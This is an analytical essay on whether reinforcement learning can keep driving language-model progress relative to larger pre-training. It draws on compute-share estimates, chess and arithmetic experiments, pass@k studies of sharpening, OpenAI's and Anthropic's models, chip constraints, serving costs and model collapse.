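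Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, it can't keep growing much faster than the total training budget. If a company's training compute quadruples every year, a tenfold increase then takes about 20 months. Before that point, a company could increase reinforcement learning tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, as soon as it had enough tasks and a stable training method. Part of the first reasoning models' rapid progress was therefore a one-time gain.

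Progress need not slow by the same amount, since developers can also get more from each unit of compute. Models improved quickly in 2026, above all in mathematics, and not all of them needed huge training runs. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most Claude models released that year used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. That is less than five times the estimate for the original GPT-4. The largest Claude models may be among the exceptions, and the figure does not separate reinforcement learning from pre-training.

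Kourabi and Patel (Dylan Patel of the newsletter SemiAnalysis, not the podcaster) are more optimistic than Ord. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), they argue that major gains were coming from increases in reinforcement-learning compute and that the leading companies were concentrating on it. Ord could accept that as a description of 2025, because they disagree about what the next increases will cost.

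### Shares of compute

Few companies publish how they divide their compute, but the available figures suggest that the amount used for reinforcement learning has risen rapidly. DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's reinforcement learning used roughly as much compute as its pre-training. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level by October but were probably close.

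*Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article from the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that Cursor disclosed using more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than had gone into pre-training its base model. The article concludes that the same is now true of the leading labs, but one specialised programming model is not enough to show that. Scale AI's estimate, reported by Kantrowitz, that more than half of its training work involves reinforcement learning doesn't show it either, because the estimate counts the company's projects, not compute.

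In the November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared post-training's position with that of pre-training at the beginning of 2023. Post-training needs more and more resources, which is quickly putting complete, frontier-level work out of reach for many researchers. This is consistent with post-training no longer being cheap, although Lambert doesn't give its share of training costs.

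Companies also may not divide compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning in the way that works best. Shen and colleagues estimated the best division of a fixed compute budget from their chess experiments. The best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The models were tiny and the best share was still rising with model size, so the result doesn't show that large developers devote too much compute to reinforcement learning.

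Comparisons of pre-training and reinforcement learning also depend on whether someone counts operations or money. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips reach 15–35% of their top speed in pre-training but about 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating answers. If chips reached 25% in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, the same number of operations would cost 2.5 times as much in reinforcement learning, so the two stages would cost the same when reinforcement learning used 40% as many operations.

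Both stages together are a small part of companies' spending on research compute. The earlier estimate for OpenAI was about a tenth, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates are uncertain, and about 40% of MiniMax's final training cost came from a single video model.

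This gives developers more room to scale up reinforcement learning than Ord's calculation suggests. Suppose final runs take 10% of a company's research compute and half of that is reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold would multiply the cost of the final run by 5.5 but raise the whole research budget by only 45%. The company could pay for part of the increase by running fewer experiments, though this would save less in practice because larger runs usually need larger experiments to prepare for them. A second tenfold increase would still be very expensive.

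### Better environments

If each set of problems has its own ceiling, a developer might gain more from better training environments than from more compute. In 2025 some people expected a sudden jump in progress for this reason. They thought companies had scaled up reinforcement learning on poor environments and would progress faster with good ones. Greenblatt disagreed in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), arguing that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvements would help sustain the trend but probably not push progress above it.

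The same reasoning applies to advances other than environments. A steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances that each look like a breakthrough to the people working on them, and progress would have slowed without them. Greenblatt counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had clearly broken the trend: large-scale deep learning and possibly the scaling of generative pre-training. Reinforcement learning had probably sped up progress somewhat in 2025, but not on that scale.

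Greenblatt considered the objection that companies had been wasting compute through badly run training, but argued that fixing this could hardly be worth more than a fourfold increase in compute, or about half a year of progress, because a company that couldn't manage a large run could always do a smaller one well. Another objection was that AI systems would soon build good environments for themselves. Greenblatt expected this to happen gradually, with AI first helping people build mediocre ones. By the August 2026 debate with Patel, Greenblatt thought AI systems were already doing much of the work of building environments.

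This argument counts against both Ord's pessimism and hopes of a sudden jump. When a policy levels off on one set of problems, it can start on a harder set, so a developer who keeps finding harder sets can keep improving the model. Redwood Research also shows how a developer could afford this. A company spending $20 billion a year could use a twentieth of it to buy a million environments at $1,000 each. Cheap AI labels would help by reducing the cost of building and checking new tasks, though they cannot reduce the cost of the compute a policy needs to practise them.

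## Whether a larger pre-trained model still pays

Better environments and cheaper labels can extend reinforcement learning on a fixed base model, and according to the sixth premise, the resulting gains do not need a larger one. Even where that is true, a larger base model might still add as much as it used to, or more.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one lowers the gain from adding the other, and complements if it raises that gain. To find out which describes pre-training and reinforcement learning, a researcher needs four scores. Let $S(b,r)$ be the score of a model with base $b$ after an amount $r$ of reinforcement learning. The test is the sign of

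$$I=\big[S(\text{large},\text{heavy})-S(\text{small},\text{heavy})\big]-\big[S(\text{large},\text{light})-S(\text{small},\text{light})\big]$$

Pre-training and post-training are complements if $I$ is positive and substitutes if it is negative. In the earlier example, $I$ is 10 if heavy post-training widens the larger model's lead from 10 points to 20, and −8 if it narrows the lead to 2. Only a negative $I$ would mean that post-training has made larger pre-training runs less valuable.

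Whether post-training appears to substitute for model size can depend on how hard the test is. Suppose heavy post-training raises a small model's score from 80% to 96% and a large model's from 90% to 98%. The lead shrinks from 10 points to 2, which looks like substitution, but the large model still makes half as many mistakes as the small one. Tests that both models nearly solve therefore make a larger base model look less useful than it is.

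### The first success

A policy learns a hard task only after it succeeds at least once. A base model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. That chance rises to 15% if the model solves the problem 1% of the time, and to 56% if it solves it 5% of the time. A better base model therefore has many more problems to learn from during reinforcement learning.

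A developer can also make up for a weak base model by sampling more. The model with a 0.1% success rate would need about 820 attempts to reach the same 56% chance of a success, and the one with a 1% rate about 82. But attempts by a small model are cheaper. Suppose a base model ten times as large costs ten times as much per attempt, so 16 attempts by the larger model cost the same as 160 by the smaller one. If the larger model's success rate is 5%, its 16 attempts have a 56% chance of producing at least one success. The smaller model's 160 attempts have an 80% chance if its success rate is 1%, but only a 15% chance if its rate is 0.1%. As a rough rule, the larger model finds first successes more cheaply when its success rate rises by a larger factor than its cost.

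Rewards for partial progress can replace some of this head start, and an AI judge can supply them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started with the desired behaviour in 3.9% of its answers, while a version with extra fine-tuning started at 26.6%. With sparse rewards, only the second version learned the behaviour. With dense rewards, which give feedback more often, both reached over 85%. The head start came from fine-tuning rather than pre-training. An older Qwen model of similar size learned under both kinds of reward without the extra fine-tuning.

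The judge also benefits from pre-training. It has to be most reliable on the hardest problems. Song and colleagues found that models with more pre-training usually gained more from checking their own answers. When a developer uses copies of one model as both policy and judge, a better base model improves both.

### Experiments that vary both stages

The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues come closest to measuring $I$ directly. They combined different amounts of pre-training with different amounts of reinforcement learning, 36 combinations in all, and fitted the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt with

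$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $L$ is the model's loss at the end of pre-training, $N$ its number of parameters, $T$ its number of pre-training tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the compute spent on reinforcement learning. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed amount of compute at which $f(L)$ gives the score. The slope $g(N,T)$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

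In the experiments, pre-training raised the slope $g$ as well as $f$, so a better base model's lead grows. The rise in $g$ was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens. Suppose a model with little pre-training gains 4 points from each tenfold increase and one with more pre-training gains 6. A lead of 5 points then grows to 9 after a hundredfold increase. The number of tokens affected $g$ more than the number of parameters did, so longer pre-training helped even when the model stayed the same size.

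Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a language model of 1 billion parameters. They took 14 versions of the model, pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and gave each the same fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The versions with more pre-training again scored higher and improved faster. On easy puzzles, however, the strongest chess models improved more slowly as their scores approached the maximum.

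Larger models show the same pattern. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the same recipe to train two base models from the Chinese company Ant Group, one with a trillion parameters and one with 104 billion, starting without any examples of reasoning. The larger model improved faster throughout and reached 89% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 72% after 5,200. But part of the larger model's advantage came from extra compute. It uses 63 billion parameters for each token, compared with 7.4 billion for the smaller one, so if their answers were equally long, its run took about six times as much compute despite having fewer steps.

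*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found that, among small models trained to use tools over many steps, those with 7 billion parameters learned faster than those with 1.5 or 3 billion, and that the gaps widened during training. The advantage may not keep growing as models get larger, since *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that larger models always learned more efficiently, but that each further increase in size added less.

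The best way to divide a budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning can change even when each makes the other more useful. For one of the small chess models, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The amount of pre-training can still grow when its share falls. If the budget grew from 100 units to 1,000 over that range, pre-training would grow from 95 units to 680. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found that pre-training should receive the largest share and that better pre-training raised the best share for reinforcement learning. In its model, though, that share rose with the budget up to a point and then fell.

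These studies all suggest that pre-training and post-training are complements on tasks that models are not yet close to mastering. Most used small models on mathematics or games, with programs checking the answers. None tested whether the pattern holds when an AI judge supplies the rewards for open-ended work.

### Sharpening or new abilities

Patel's sceptic argued in 2023 that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already has. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a researcher samples $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

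$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

Training can raise one and lower the other. The example below has two problems.

| Model | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
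| Base model | 10% of the time | 2% of the time | 6% | Nearly 100% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% of the time | Never | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses explain little of this. The researchers read the base model's correct answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of them found at least one with valid reasoning. Distillation, by contrast, let models solve problems that had been out of reach.

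Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a similar conclusion from 20 released models, all of which were already reasoning models when reinforcement learning began. When answers had to fit within 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in accuracy came from whether the model finished within the limit. Given 64,000 tokens, the original models caught up on most of the problems where training had helped. When both had enough tokens, the trained models' main advantage was reliability. Problems that only the trained models could solve added at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models seemed able to solve, and confirmed just 3.5% of them.

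However, training does more than make a model's favourite answers more common. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version that reinforcement learning had improved from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 competition problems. Sharpening the base model's own probabilities brought no gain. Letting the base model write, but using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed (about 4% of the time), raised accuracy to 18.4%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%.

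The base model could therefore do most of the reasoning but did not make a few important choices by itself. The combination also kept more of the base model's variety. In 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the trained model solved 61.4%.

A controlled study suggests why researchers disagree. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025) pre-trained small models on invented arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of the same length raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on harder problems. Ordinary mathematics tests may resemble the first case, because pre-training text already covers their material well.

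The same study tested whether a skill would carry over to problems with a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning transferred the skill only when pre-training had included enough examples of the new setting. It failed when the new setting made up none or 0.1% of the relevant pre-training examples, but succeeded at 1%, even on the hardest problems.

Early in training, Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model solved a growing share of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. That share then stopped growing while ordinary accuracy kept rising. To keep it growing, a developer may have to add information from outside the model being trained. Cai, Fang and colleagues did this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). They found problems near the edge of a model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions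 to about 20 of them, and then returned to reinforcement learning. Three such rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The method used few teacher solutions, but the developer of the strongest model would have to get them from people or from the model's own rare successes.

Even if reinforcement learning only "sharpens" a model, making its existing abilities more reliable, the practical effect can be large. If a software task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time, it finishes about one task in a million. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it finishes about 36% of tasks. No developer would sample a million attempts at a week-long project, so in practice the trained model has a new ability. This supports the fifth premise, that reinforcement learning adds useful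 skill, even if Yue and colleagues are right about where the skill comes from. It gives little support to the sixth, because a base model with more abilities gives reinforcement learning more to make reliable.

### OpenAI's long reliance on one base model

OpenAI's models are the strongest commercial evidence that progress does not always need a larger base model. The analysts Kourabi and Patel claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. If they are right, post-training alone drove 18 months of improvement, but OpenAI has not disclosed this itself. Consistent with their claim, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's lower training compute, compared with its predecessor GPT-4.5, to OpenAI's focus on post-training a smaller model.

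If Kourabi and Patel are right, the gains did not need a larger base model, but their account can't show what the same post-training would have achieved on a larger one. They also write that OpenAI had problems with pre-training, which it has since fixed, so it did not keep the old base model entirely by choice. Its competitors gained a lot from larger pre-training runs. The analysts estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pre-train it.

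GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, seemed to show that a larger base model no longer helped much. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes its reception as disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told the newsletter that, as he understood it, OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic.

But OpenAI had not given GPT-4.5 the kind of reasoning training that produced o1. People were comparing a large base model after light post-training, $S(\text{large},\text{light})$, with smaller ones after heavier or better post-training, $S(\text{small},\text{heavy})$. We can't determine the sign of $I$ from these two scores alone. The comparison does show that in early 2025 a developer could improve a model's programming more cheaply through post-training than through a larger pre-trained model.

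### Two smaller developers

Cursor says reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training the base model. That ratio can be high because a company does a lot of reinforcement learning or because its base model is modest, and it doesn't show how much a larger base model would have helped. Kourabi and Patel think data from users lets companies like Cursor train competitive models without a leading lab's resources. Post-training may be the better investment for such a company simply because it can't afford a very large pre-training run and has data that others lack.

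Microsoft AI, which had the money to pre-train, built a new base model for MAI-Thinking-1. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI trained it on 30 trillion tokens and then on another 3.55 trillion chosen to emphasise science, mathematics and programming. By the standard formula, this took about $7\times10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly a third of the estimate for the original GPT-4. Microsoft AI then began reinforcement learning without any examples of reasoning.

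The result was a strong reasoning model from a pre-training run much smaller than the largest of its time, which gives the sixth premise limited support. Reinforcement learning was not the only cause. Microsoft also developed the base model through a long series of experiments on its design and data, which can improve a model without making it bigger. Microsoft warns, however, that improvements found at small scale often shrink at larger ones.

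### The jump with Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) combines many benchmark results into one score and compares how fast the company's best models improved before and after a chosen point. With Mythos, the later pace was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier pace, depending on the point chosen. The score for Mythos itself is uncertain because few benchmarks were still hard enough to measure it.

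Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers and kept the details secret. Ryan Greenblatt expected larger or better pre-training had driven much of the jump, and speculated from Anthropic's supply of chips that training Mythos had taken around $10^{27}$ FLOP. If so, it used about 50 times as much compute as the original GPT-4.

Greenblatt's guess and Anthropic's explanation can both be true, since researchers may have found a better way to pre-train. Mythos also went through what Anthropic calls substantial post-training, and an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from a bigger run, a better recipe or more reinforcement learning. To the extent that Greenblatt is right about the cause, the jump is evidence that pre-training could still improve models. Anthropic was also getting good results from smaller runs, since most of its models that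 year reportedly used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP.

### Stalled or short of chips

Before Mythos appeared, Toby Ord argued that pre-training's contribution to AI progress had roughly halved since before GPT-4. Ord accepts that scaling laws, which predict how a model's loss falls with more compute, may still hold. But Ord argues that developers now increase pre-training compute less than threefold a year, down from more than tenfold, and that each tenfold increase brings less practical benefit than before, perhaps because developers had already used all the books and were left with text such as Reddit comments. As evidence, Ord cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI soon withdrew, and xAI, which used more compute than its competitors without producing the best model.

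Others think pre-training only paused while companies waited for chips. You's figures in Transformer make this plausible. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as powerful, so a run 100 times as large would need about 800,000 H100s for the same length of time. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Even a run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 chips for months.

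Reasoning training came first because it offered similar gains to larger pre-training at a small fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, expected pre-training to become attractive again once the easy gains from reasoning had gone. His view fits the fact that early reinforcement learning was cheap only while it was a small part of training.

Ord does not dispute that pre-training runs grew more slowly, and a shortage of chips explains why. The shortage does not explain why a given increase in compute should help less, as Ord also claims, but the evidence for that claim is thin. GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 used only about ten times more than GPT-4. That is half a step on a logarithmic scale, so people who expected a full step would have been disappointed even if the returns had not changed. A run of $10^{27}$ FLOP would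 be about 85% of a full step beyond GPT-4. Mythos may have come from a run of that size, and it did not disappoint. xAI's results are harder to explain this way, though its training methods may have been worse. A researcher at Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result.

If pre-training paused for lack of chips, its contribution to AI progress should recover as the data centres that companies have ordered come into use, but more chips will help less if good text is running out. You's forecast did not include another run of $10^{27}$ FLOP before 2027, but Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic had done one by April 2026.

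### Serving costs

A larger model costs more each time someone uses it. Processing a token takes about $2N$ FLOP, where $N$ is the number of parameters in use, so over its lifetime a model takes

$$C\approx 6NT+2NQ$$

for pre-training on $T$ tokens and then serving $Q$ tokens to users. The two terms are equal when $Q=3T$. After 30 trillion tokens of pre-training, a service that handles a trillion tokens a day would use as much compute on its users within three months as it had used on pre-training.

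Halving $N$ halves the compute needed for every later answer, so a developer with many users will often train a small model on far more data than would be efficient for training alone. Microsoft's experiments on model design mostly used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, near the most efficient ratio for training. Its main runs use 500 to 1,000 because, it says, it needs a compact model that can handle heavy use. Long reasoning strengthens this incentive because it multiplies $Q$. Reinforcement learning does too, since the model being trained has to generate all its practice answers.

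A company may therefore sell a small model even though a larger one would be better. Ord thinks pre-training stalled partly because large models are hard to serve economically. But the size of the models a company sells is a poor guide to the value of large pre-training runs, because a large model can also be used to train a small one. Tang and colleagues tried this with their two models.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2026 |
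|---|---|---|
| 104 billion parameters, own reinforcement learning | 71.2% | 65.3% |
| 104 billion parameters, imitating the larger model's solutions | 86.2% | 78.0% |
| 1 trillion parameters, own reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 84.2% |

The smaller model recovered most of the difference by imitating the larger one, at about an eighth of the cost per token. If a company distils its largest model into a cheaper one, users may never see the large model. Its pre-training still improved the smaller model, but the improvement would look to outsiders like a gain from post-training.

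### Model-written text in pre-training

If good human text is running out, language models can write more. Anthropic included text from other models in the data for Mythos. Microsoft used no synthetic text to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove AI-generated pages from its web data. Both companies produced strong models, so neither choice is clearly necessary at current scales.

The main objection to training on model-written text is model collapse, the gradual loss of quality when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output. Rare material disappears first. Suppose an idea appears in one document out of 10,000, and a model learns this rate correctly, then writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the idea, in which case the successor cannot learn it.

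Errors also accumulate. Imagine that each model only has to learn an average, such as the usual length of a sentence, and that learning it from one batch of text adds a random error with variance $v$. If every generation trains only on the previous model's text, the errors add up, and after $k$ generations the variance is $kv$. If developers instead keep the original text and every later batch, and train on all of it, the newest batch is only a $1/k$ share of the data. The variance is then

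$$v\left(1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right)<1.65\,v$$

After 100 generations, the error variance is 100 times that of the first model in the first case and only about 1.6 times in the second. Keeping the original data also keeps the rare idea from vanishing completely. This supports the reply that commenters under Nesov's post made to the collapse objection.

The calculation assumes random errors. If every model makes the same mistake, such as writing in an overly confident tone, keeping the old text dilutes the mistake but does not remove it. The share of original text also shrinks as the collection grows, and a developer who collects new web pages may not know which ones a model wrote. Filtering out wrong solutions with a program or a judge can help.

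AI labels can improve pre-training as well as post-training. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI reuses data from its post-training programmes in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning in which the model still predicts the next token but on more selective text. In arithmetic experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, replacing some reinforcement learning with mid-training, for the same total compute, improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone. If an AI judge selects good solutions for mid-training, the next round of reinforcement learning starts from a better model, so cheaper labels can give a developer more reason to invest in the base model.
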